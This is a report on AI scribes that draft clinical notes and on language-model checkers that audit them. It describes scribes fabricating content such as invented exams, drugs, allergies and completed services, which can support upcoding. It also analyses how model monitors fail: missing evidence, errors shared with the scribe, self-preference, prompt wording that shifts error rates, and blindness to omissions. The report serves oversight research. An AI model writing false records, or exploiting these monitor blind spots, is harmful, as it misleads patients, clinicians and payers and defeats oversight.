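# When AI writes clinical records and AI audits them

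## How a medical visit becomes a note, a billing code and a payment

A clinical note is the written account of a patient's visit. Other clinicians use it to continue the patient's care, and in the United States it is also the main evidence for the bill. A coder translates the note into standard codes, the clinic sends the codes to an insurer as a claim, and the insurer pays based on them. People once did nearly all of this work. AI systems now draft notes from recorded conversations, propose or assign the codes, and help insurers decide which claims to question. As a result, one model may write a record that another model examines more closely than any person does.

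The value of such a reading matters to everyone who pays for health care. It also matters for scalable oversight, the search in AI safety for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check themselves, often with the help of other models. Medical billing has an unusually long history of the same difficulty. Hospitals and clinics write the records that determine their own income, and auditors have looked for inflated coding since the 1980s.

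### From the conversation to the signed note

The process starts with the ambient scribe, an AI tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note. Clinics and hospitals buy it from software vendors, mainly to save clinicians time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that the average US clinician works 57 hours a week, seven of them on administrative tasks. The report cites an American Medical Association (AMA) survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

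*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) breaks the scribe's work into stages. A microphone in a phone or tablet captures the sound. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript and tries to label each speaker. A language model then turns the transcript into a draft with the usual parts of a clinical note, including the "assessment and plan", which lists each problem and what the clinician intends to do about it. Each later stage works only from the output of the one before. If the software attributes a doctor's question to the patient, the language model receives a false fact and cannot check it against the visit. The recording also misses anything nobody said aloud, such as a gesture or a private doubt about a diagnosis.

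Some products store the audio, and others process it as it arrives. GAO points out that some tools may not store recordings and transcripts, which limits how well a provider can independently assess the tools' accuracy. There are good reasons to delete recordings, since they contain intimate details that a breach could expose and, as Kuhn notes, can become relevant in a lawsuit. But the recording or transcript is the best evidence for checking the note later, and once the vendor has deleted both, an auditor has little beyond the memories of the people who were in the room.

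The draft becomes the record when the clinician signs it. In *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, Noridian, a contractor for Medicare (the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities), treats the signature as the clinician's affirmation that the note adequately documents the care. The July 2025 version of a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician's signature on records that AI has transcribed, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. CMS may deny a claim if the signature is missing, according to its *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024).

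Much therefore depends on how closely clinicians read the notes before they sign. Researchers can measure this only indirectly, by counting edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. In the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words, and they left 14.9 percent of these notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 percent of words changed to 69.3 percent.

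These numbers need caution because the vendor supplied the metric, the physicians were volunteers, and a count of words treats a wrong dose the same as a misplaced adverb. A light edit may also mean the draft was good. Still, the physicians in the pilot rated 356 drafts for safety and found an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3 percent of them, so a clinician who habitually signs without changes will probably sign some notes with such errors.

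Other data suggest that few clinicians accept AI drafts unchanged. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes from 34,726 visits at the University of California, Irvine, and grouped 207 clinicians by how much medical and lay vocabulary each one changed. Most (175) edited moderately, 28 rewrote heavily, and four accepted drafts with essentially no change. When clinicians edit, they mostly change substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the same institution and found changes to tests and orders in 40.0 percent, symptoms in 30.3 percent, medications in 27.3 percent and diagnoses in 25.9 percent. Style or tone changed in only 7.2 percent.

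For auditing, whether clinicians add or delete text may matter more than how many edits they make. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians reviewing 248 drafts added a median of 50 words per draft and deleted a median of zero. Filling gaps is useful, but it leaves in place any sentence that should not be there. Results from one department prove little about other settings, and clinicians at Irvine deleted a good deal of text. Even so, a clinician who has just finished the visit will notice a missing symptom more readily than a plausible sentence that doesn't belong.

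### From the signed note to the payment

Next, a coder or a coding program reads the signed note and picks codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services the clinician provided. According to GAO, tools that suggest codes to human coders are already widely used, and newer ones can assign codes on their own. One developer reported accuracy above 95 percent at a five-hospital system, whose emergency departments cut their coding costs by more than $1 million a year. Accuracy here usually means agreement with the codes a trained coder would choose from the same note, so a tool could score perfectly even if the note were false.

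How codes determine payment depends on the setting. For an office visit, the key code is the visit level, usually a number from 1 to 5 that reflects the visit's complexity or length. Clinicians may choose the level by the total time they spent on the visit that day or by the difficulty of their medical decision making. The patient's history and physical examination no longer affect the choice, according to CMS's *Evaluation & Management Services*. The rules, set out in AMA's *CPT® Evaluation and Management (E/M) Code and Guideline Changes* (2022), divide decision making into three elements: the number and complexity of the problems addressed, the data reviewed, and the risk of the treatment decisions. To be billed at a given level based on decision making, a visit must reach that level on two of the three elements.

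For an inpatient stay, Medicare generally pays the hospital a fixed amount that depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category based largely on the patient's diagnoses and procedures. A complication in the record can move the stay into a higher-paying group. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, the government pays the insurer for each member and pays more for members whose diagnoses predict higher costs. The diagnoses that raise this payment are called risk-adjusting diagnoses, or often HCCs, after the "hierarchical condition categories" that contain them.

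All these rules reward a fuller note, and a fuller note can be accurate. A doctor who manages three problems but writes up two has under-billed, and a scribe that records the third raises the payment legitimately. ASPE's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), a literature review from the policy office of the US health department, makes this point about the higher billing that some studies find after scribes are adopted. Coding intensity is the neutral term for how severe or complex the codes make patients and visits look. The contract determines who benefits when it rises. In traditional Medicare, the extra revenue goes to clinicians and health systems. In Medicare Advantage, it goes first to the insurer, and clinicians receive some of it only if their contract shares it. In either case, GAO lists insurers, employers, patients and taxpayers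 among those who may bear the cost.

Upcoding means billing a code that pays more than the patient's condition or the care given justifies. The False Claims Act is the main federal law against it. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government owes up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies. An honest mistake does not violate the Act, but the government can still demand its money back.

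Insurers now use AI too. ASPE describes tools that compare patients' records with an insurer's criteria for approving treatment, and others that Medicare Advantage insurers use to find errors in diagnosis codes. In January 2026, CMS began the WISeR Model, a six-year trial in which technology companies use AI to help review whether certain services are medically necessary. An insurer can also be involved in both writing and checking records. One supports a scribe that drafts notes and flags errors in them, along with a linked tool that shows clinicians how the insurer will process a claim before they submit it.

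Insurers pay most claims without anyone reading the note, and later audits cover only a sample. CMS estimates from 2024 data that 10.3 percent of payments for visit codes, about $3.9 billion, were improper. Incorrect coding accounted for 49.1 percent of the improper payments, insufficient documentation for 34.1 percent and missing documentation for 13.1 percent. The rest came from errors such as duplicate payments and ineligible patients. Reviewers can find all of these errors by comparing a claim with its paperwork, but a complete, signed note that is untrue would not fall into any of these categories.

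### What an audit can ask

That gap exists because "audit" can mean several different comparisons. An auditor can check whether the note matches the visit, whether the code matches the note, or whether the payment matches the patient's need. People often treat these as one check, but each requires different evidence.

To check a note against the visit, an auditor needs independent evidence of what happened. For *How accurate is the medical record*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) got this evidence by sending actors with concealed recorders to doctors' offices as patients. Across 105 visits, they found 181 items falsely documented in the notes and 455 left out. People wrote those notes, so AI did not create the problem, and the researchers concluded that nobody should assume the record reflects the care delivered. Ambient scribes could make this comparison far cheaper, since a microphone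 is already running. ASPE mentions random audits of audio against approved notes as a safeguard against upcoding, but these are possible only where someone has kept the audio.

Checking the code against the note is the easiest comparison to automate because it requires only the note and the rulebook, but it also depends the most on what the writer recorded. AMA's *CPT® Evaluation and Management (E/M) revisions FAQs* states that a coder should not judge whether an illness is stable or worsening, because that judgment belongs to the clinician. This sensible rule means that a coder, human or machine, must accept the clinician's description.

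Whether the payment matches the patient's need is a medical question. CMS calls medical necessity the main criterion for payment, in addition to the requirements of the individual code, and says the amount of documentation should not be the primary influence on the level billed. To judge necessity, an auditor needs information about the patient from outside the note, such as earlier records, prescriptions or test results.

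### An invented visit

In this invented case, a woman with high blood pressure sees her regular doctor for a check-up. Her blood pressure is where the doctor wants it, and the doctor renews her prescription. On her way out, she mentions that she also has diabetes, that a specialist manages it, and that her last results were fine. The doctor says, "Good," and the visit ends after twelve minutes.

The doctor addressed one stable chronic illness, which counts as low complexity under the AMA rules. Managing a prescription drug counts as moderate risk, but the doctor reviewed almost no data, so only one of the three elements reaches the moderate level and the visit is a level 3. The diabetes doesn't raise the level, because a problem counts only if the clinician evaluates or treats it, and noting that another professional is managing it does not qualify.

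But the scribe's draft contains this line in the assessment and plan: "Type 2 diabetes, stable. Continue metformin, recheck in three months." The doctor skims the draft and signs. The note now shows two stable chronic illnesses, which is moderate complexity. Together with the prescription, that meets two of the three elements, so the coding software correctly assigns the note level 4. *Code the visit just by looking at your assessment and plan* (Millette, 2022) advises doctors to write the problem, its status and the treatment in a single sentence, as the false line does, so that they can read the level of most visits straight from it.

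An auditor who receives only the note will pass the claim, and should, because the code matches the note. A more diligent auditor might pull the patient's other records, but would find a real diabetes diagnosis and a real metformin prescription from the specialist, and so become more confident in the wrong answer. The only false statement in the paperwork is that this doctor dealt with the diabetes on this day, and only the recording can show that it is false.

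Real drafts contain errors of this type. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine. Three of them described drafts that picked up secondary issues and turned keywords into separate diagnoses, and one of the three had seen old diagnoses, mentioned in conversation, appear in the assessment and plan. Taylor reports that at Davis, one of the errors physicians rated most dangerous was a draft wrongly stating that a patient should continue the current dose of metformin. Interviews cannot establish how common such errors are, and the Irvine clinicians had caught the errors they described. Several also told Guo and colleagues that they add detail to drafts to support billing, so the clinician's review is not a neutral check on errors that increase payment.

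Auditors without recordings can still look for patterns across many notes. *Trust, But Verify!*, UTHealth Houston's guide to auditing scribe notes, lists warning signs such as notes much longer than a clinician used to write, identical wording across visits and a growing share of high-level visits. A thousand visits like the invented one would increase that share, but so would a thousand in which the scribe accurately recorded work that doctors used to leave out, and auditors cannot tell the two apart from the totals alone.

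### How a check can fail

Suppose the clinic assigns a second AI system, a checker, to review the scribe's note. The checker may be unable to detect the error. If it receives only the signed note, the line about diabetes looks like any other. A more capable model would do no better, because the missing information is not in its input.

Giving the checker the transcript removes that obstacle, but the checker may still make the same error as the scribe. If the speech-recognition software lost the patient's remark about her specialist, both systems work from the same faulty text. Even with a perfect transcript, two language models trained on similar medical writing may both associate a mention of diabetes with "continue metformin", so the checker may approve that line for the same bad reason the scribe wrote it.

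A checker that has the evidence and ability to find an error may also still pass it. A model may favor text that resembles its own, or the clinic may have set up the review to look for billable diagnoses the doctor forgot rather than unsupported ones. The clinic's reports show all of these failures as notes that passed review, but they need different fixes. Keeping the recording helps if the checker lacked evidence. If the two systems share a mistake, a checker with different training that makes its own transcript of the audio may help. Neither measure does much if the review's owner earns more when the note passes.

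## Three commercial scribes audited by language models

A checker that sees only the signed note cannot find a false line like the one about diabetes. In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues, in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes and had language models compare each of the 565 resulting notes with the full transcript. The models confirmed at least one error in 31.3 percent of the notes. When the researchers gave one of the models a different instruction on a sample of the notes, the share it flagged rose from 27.8 percent to 96.5 percent.

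### How the census counted errors

The team tested the scribes without real patients, using 57 recorded consultations between British clinicians and actors, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios the team wrote, 30 of which deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle. These details did not inflate the results, since the notes from the British recordings had errors more than twice as often. Two of the products received replayed audio. The third received the transcript directly and produced two versions of each note, so it supplied half the sample. The researchers could not get version numbers for any of the products and collected some notes in June and the rest in August, so another team could repeat the method but probably not on the same software.

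Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, read every note twelve times. On eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and on the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine further. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each reviewed those candidates against the whole note and transcript, under instructions to refute each one if they reasonably could. Both models rejected 4,663 candidates and both accepted 423. They split on the other 812, and a third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those, bringing the total number of accepted errors to 618.

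Several passes could find the same mistake, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent only about 265 distinct errors. This double counting does not affect the share of notes with at least one error.

Claude Opus 5 was stricter than GPT-5.5 on the candidates Claude itself had proposed, rejecting 90.6 percent of them while GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3 percent. The panel could judge only what Claude had noticed, which is a bigger weakness than any leniency by Claude toward its own candidates. Nobody examined the 7,780 candidates Claude set aside as unimportant, and any error it overlooked on all twelve passes was not counted.

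Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and a clinician from outside the study upheld 12 of 12. The researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. In total they accepted 45 of the 46 items, which suggests that few of the 618 findings are false alarms. But the samples contained no deliberately false claims of error, so a clinician who agreed with everything would have produced nearly the same result.

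### What the scribes got wrong

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Another note replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

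Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues found such errors in ten consultations. They could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of how many of the other consultations were remote.

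Scribes also recorded plans as completed acts. They recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG) that the clinic still had to arrange as performed that day, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. The researchers did not code the notes for billing, but these errors could clearly affect it, because a clinic can charge for an ECG and prescriptions help determine the visit level.

Some of the errors may be less common in clinics that connect the scribe to the patient's record. None of the products in the census had access to a record, and they often filled gaps with invented details. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 percent. The rate for connected scribes could be lower or higher than that, since a record might also prevent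 other errors, or give the scribe old diagnoses to copy.

The census included no clinician-written notes of the same consultations, so it cannot show whether AI scribes make more errors than people. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration did compare AI notes with human ones, as UW Medicine (2026) reported. According to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*, blinded raters preferred the human notes in all five simulated cases. The gap was widest for a case of back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes scored 20.3. But these scores cover qualities such as organization and thoroughness, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a note contains errors.

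### How the instruction changed the error rate

To find out how much the panel's instruction had affected the count, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 candidate errors. The original instruction was strict, meaning that it required more proof to call something an error, so a checker following it would report fewer errors. It allowed the model to excuse a passage as a paraphrase, a documentation convention, a justified inference or clinically immaterial, and it ended: "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." The lenient instruction described an informal review before sign-off, included the question "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" and counted minor and arguable errors.

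| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld (of 1,295) | Notes with an error (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) |

The first and last rows have the same model, evidence and settings. Claude again upheld all 121 errors it had upheld the first time and added 902 more, so it was applying a lower standard to the same evidence. The effect was greatest for text under the wrong heading, which is easy to defend but also easy to want fixed. The strict panel upheld 4.3 percent of those candidates, compared with 88.5 percent for the lenient reviewer.

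Under the strict standard, the panel more often upheld candidate errors that a model can settle by looking something up. Across the whole census, it upheld 32.2 percent of candidates about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6 percent of those about fabricated content, but only 6.1 percent of omissions and 4.5 percent of plans written as done or definite. This is awkward for a billing audit, because recording a plan as a completed service is one of the errors closest to upcoding.

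The instruction also affected how the products compared. The strict panel upheld 4.5 times as large a share of candidates for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio fell to 1.2 and the two worst products swapped places. A hospital comparing vendors could therefore get a different ranking by rewording the prompt.

The choice of model mattered too, though less. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude did. But adding GPT-5.5 and the tiebreaker to Claude raised the share of upheld candidates by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the number of flagged notes stayed at 32. The panel accepted 38 candidates that Claude had rejected and rejected 25 that Claude had accepted.

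The voting rule explains much of this. When GPT-5.5 accepted a candidate error and Claude did not, the panel upheld it only if GPT-5.4 accepted it too, and across the census GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude in 531 of the 812 splits. If the panel had upheld every candidate that either GPT-5.5 or Claude accepted, it would have kept at least the 230 that GPT-5.5 accepted alone. A clinic that buys a second checker from another company should therefore ask what happens when the two disagree.

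None of the four rows gives the true error rate. The two instructions are deliberately far apart, and most human reviewers would probably fall somewhere between them. Claude had also proposed all the candidates, so its 79.0 percent partly reflects Claude confirming its own proposals. The clinicians who accepted all 13 rejected candidates seem closer to the lenient standard, but they accepted nearly everything else too. The experiment shows that an audit's error rate means little unless the reader knows what the checker was told to count as an error.

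### Why published error rates disagree

Two scribe vendors each graded their own product and similarly found that the results depended on the standard used. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge reviewed notes from 100 consultations twice. The first prompt defined a hallucination as anything the conversation did not directly state, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2 percent. The judge flagged "emesis" where the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril where the patient had used the brand name Zestril. The second prompt allowed paraphrases and medically reasonable inferences, and the rate fell to 9.1 percent, close to the 10.4 percent that human annotators found. The second judge could also consult a medical knowledge base, so the new wording does not explain the whole drop. The similar averages also do not show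 that the judge and the annotators flagged the same statements.

The first prompt was too literal for medicine, but the second carries a risk for billing. The second prompt let the judge accept a possible specialist referral that the doctor never mentioned, because such a referral is standard care. In the invented visit, the judge should still flag the metformin under the second prompt, since nobody named the drug. But if the draft had said "Type 2 diabetes, stable, continue current treatment", the judge might have accepted the line as a reasonable inference, and the note would have supported the same higher code.

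Fox and colleagues describe the other vendor study, a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2 percent of the same notes. By contrast, the two clinicians in the census accepted almost every error pointed out to them. The studies used different notes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the results of human review also depend on how the task is set. Auditors also can't rely on doctors to agree on what counts as an error. In a separate Bergman study, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

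Audits differ in the types of error they find as well as the number. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), medical residents and researchers read 11 scripts aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's. Fox and colleagues cite two more studies, in which omissions made up 76.3 percent of errors (Anderson and colleagues) and 86.3 percent (Kernberg and colleagues). In Fox and colleagues' own census, omissions made up 23.1 percent.

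Some of this spread comes from the scribes, since Biro's two products differed by 29 points under the same reviewers. But much of the reason for the census's low figure is how its panel judged omissions. Claude proposed more omissions than any other specific type of error, and the panel rejected nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of those rejections and found that in 26, the missing fact was unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note. In another ten, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. An auditor who expects an allergy to appear in the allergy section would call that an omission, but the panel did not. Biro's residents had also just spoken the missing words, which must have made gaps easier to notice. Model checkers may also be worse at noticing missing information, a possibility that Fox's team tested in a companion benchmark.

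The two studies that agree most closely both counted omissions. Physicians in the Davis pilot reported them in 18 percent of the drafts they rated, according to Taylor, and the census found them in 15.4 percent of notes. The methods otherwise had so little in common that the agreement may be a coincidence.

Other studies report errors per sentence, which makes the rates look much smaller. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors reviewed 450 AI-written notes, two to each note. They found that 1.47 percent of the sentences in the notes were hallucinated and 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts were omitted. That is roughly two hallucinated sentences for every five notes and nearly four omitted sentences per note. Omissions made up 90 percent of these errors and 77 percent of those that could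 change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Error counts depend on the instructions given to the model that writes the note, as well as those given to the model that checks it. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 setups on the same 25 consultations. One revised prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10, but having the model extract facts from the transcript before writing raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. An average over all 18 setups therefore reflects a series of experiments more than the performance of any product a clinic could buy.

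### Ontario's tests of twenty scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 scribe vendors. Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals from two health agencies compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The auditors later reviewed the professionals' comments.

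All 20 approved products made errors. Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, six of them in both. These figures count products, each tested on two recordings, so "12 of 20" does not mean that 60 percent of notes had the wrong drug.

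The true performance may have been worse. Vendors produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that nothing in the procedure would have stopped a vendor from processing the recordings several times and submitting the best result.

The errors also had little influence on who won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for having a presence in Ontario. The agency set no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still passed. Supply Ontario has since agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight.

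The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors occurred in testing, not during patients' appointments, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but a test before purchase is useful only if its results indicate how the product will perform in later use. In a news article in the medical journal JMIR, physicians objected that the tests dated from 2024 and that doctors are expected to review the drafts. The tests' age is a fair concern because vendors update their products often, although the 2026 census also found wrong drugs and invented findings. Neither Ontario nor Fox and colleagues measured how many of these errors a clinician would catch before signing, so the value of the doctors' review remains unknown.

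## Why model checkers miss what a note leaves out

A checker can compare a false line in a note with the transcript, but when the note omits a fact that the visit established, there is no line to compare. Omissions can harm patients, as when an allergy goes unrecorded, and they can also raise a payment. Suppose the scribe in the invented visit had written "Type 2 diabetes, recent results fine" and left out that a specialist manages the condition. Every word would be true, but the note would suggest that this doctor had assessed the diabetes, and it could support the higher code.

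In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues, who also conducted the census of three scribes, published *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a test of whether language-model judges can find such gaps. The judges scored pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single planted error. They usually gave the flawed note the lower score when a fact had been added or altered, but most did little better than chance when a fact had been removed.

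### How the team built the test notes

To measure how often checkers miss omissions, researchers need notes whose omissions they already know. Clinicians' own notes, which researchers usually treat as the complete version, also leave things out. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 such notes from two public collections with their transcripts. All 98 had at least one discrepancy that could affect how a reader understood or treated the patient. The British notes averaged 10.7 of these discrepancies and the American ones 7.1. Many were omitted facts, and in some the note turned a guess into a certainty, as when "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

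The audit was strict and the British notes are brief by design, so these counts probably make the notes look worse than they are. But even a sensible brief note is a poor standard for grading a scribe. A scribe graded against it would be marked down for recording a true fact that the clinician had skipped, and its omissions would go uncounted wherever the clinician had left out the same thing.

The team therefore built its answer key from the transcripts. Claude Opus 5 read each transcript, without any note, and listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each. Three more model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, for trivia or missing essentials, and for information that could not have come from the transcript. The team tested this process on consultations it had written itself, for which it already had fact lists. The model recovered 646 of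 the 650 facts, but it also listed far more facts per consultation than the human writers had, 42.4 compared with 24.1. The team then kept only the facts whose absence would make a note deficient.

Models then used these fact sheets to correct the clinicians' notes and produce the clean notes, though 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest final check. Next, they made one change to each copy of a clean note, removing a fact in 298 copies and adding or altering one in 202. Five of the 500 pairs came from consultations the team had used to develop a prompt, so the main results exclude them and cover 293 omissions, 202 additions or alterations, and 112 clean notes.

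Two models graded how much each missing fact mattered, and the team took the lower grade when they disagreed. A fact is critical if losing it could change the patient's care or create a safety risk, as with a drug allergy. It is supporting if losing it only weakens the record, and peripheral if losing it has no likely clinical consequence. Of the 293 omissions, 151 were critical, 103 supporting and 39 peripheral. Before the team wrote definitions for the grades, agreement between two models was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the definitions, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set.

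Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes are repetitive. The clean notes stated 32 percent of their facts in more than one place. When the team tried to remove every mention of a fact, 44 percent of the attempts failed its checks, usually because a mention had survived or the note no longer read naturally. The team therefore also made pairs that deliberately leave a trace of the fact. In 150 of the omissions no trace of the fact remains, in 86 a fragment remains, and in 57 the note still states the fact in full somewhere else.

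### Two ways to score a checker

Fox and colleagues' first measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin, with a tie counting as half:

paired discrimination = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. On omissions, the best ordinary judge put 43 percent of pairs in the right order and tied on 41 percent, for a score of about 0.63.

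A clinic cannot use this measure because it never has the complete twin. It has only a single note, which the checker either flags or passes. Judging a checker on single notes requires two rates. The detection rate is the share of notes with an omission that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean notes that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a checker that flags everything detects every omission. Fox and colleagues count a checker as usable if it flags flawed notes more often than clean ones, by more than chance would explain, and flags at most 10 percent of the clean ones.

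The team tested eight simple judges, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The judges differed in whether they were told to check completeness as well as accuracy, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the team asked once or combined eight answers. Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The judge that scored 0.50 had not been told to look for missing information, but the four that had been told to still reached only 0.54 to 0.63.

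None of the eight model judges was usable on single notes. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the clean ones, a difference that chance could explain. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged more than 40 percent of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about 32 percent of the clean notes.

The result for false content also holds outside the benchmark. The best judge scored 0.83 on clinical texts in which independent physicians had labeled the errors. The team had no such outside labels for omissions, so the omission result depends on the team's own answer key.

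### Why a gap is hard to find

Fox and colleagues say model checkers miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to point at. A judge can check a suspicious sentence by searching the transcript for support, but to notice a missing sentence, it must first identify the fact that should have been there.

The idea builds on *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test outside medicine. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its content deleted, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The models had both versions and could have found every deletion by comparing them line by line, as a simple program could. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 percent on a score that penalizes both missed lines and wrong answers. When the researchers inserted text from Harry Potter instead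 of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on code. Harry Potter text stands out in a poem, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to find.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism through which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. Attention can only connect to text that is present, so it has nothing to connect to where a line has been deleted. When the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent. This is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it, since the markers also show how many lines are missing and where. Markers would not help with clinical notes, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

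Omissions may also be inherently harder to catch than false statements. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question, and had models review them. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check an answer that is on the page, but to find a missing one it has to work out the full list, which is as hard as writing the key. Working out the list is easier when a short rule defines it, such as "every word here with a double letter". Once GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, it listed the members of such sets about as well as it judged them one at a time, but no short rule defines what belongs in a clinical note.

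If judges fail because they have nothing to check, rephrasing the question should not help much, and in the omission benchmark it did not. Asking about completeness, using scores instead of yes or no, and combining eight answers each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.04 or 0.05 on average. The team also reworded the prompt of a judge that its company, Composo, uses in its product. The original prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". When the team deleted that line, the judge's detection rate fell from 16.4 to 13.1 percent. With an added instruction to report significant omissions, it rose to 25.6 percent, but every version flagged 12.1 percent of the clean notes, above the team's limit.

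An automated search for better prompts did no better at first. The team used GEPA, a program in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score higher. The most promising prompt beat the original by 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original on 47 new ones.

In all these tests, the judge answered without reasoning first, which takes less compute. Allowing a plain judge to reason raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, so the lack of reasoning explains part of the weakness. But reasoning barely helped when the judge used the team's prompt designed specifically to catch omissions. Reasoning also improved the judges' results on added and altered facts, and the gap between those results and the results on omissions grew, although that comparison included only 20 pairs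 with added or altered facts.

### Listing the facts before checking the note

It did help to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions whose answers a judge can look up, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Fox and colleagues ended up with two versions of this approach.

One checker is a pipeline of several models. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists about 39 facts. GPT-5.5 removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. GPT-5.4 then looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent, and GPT-5.5 rechecks the absent ones. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions (72 of 293) and 2.7 percent of the clean notes (3 of 112). Each flag includes the missing fact, so a clinician knows what to look for.

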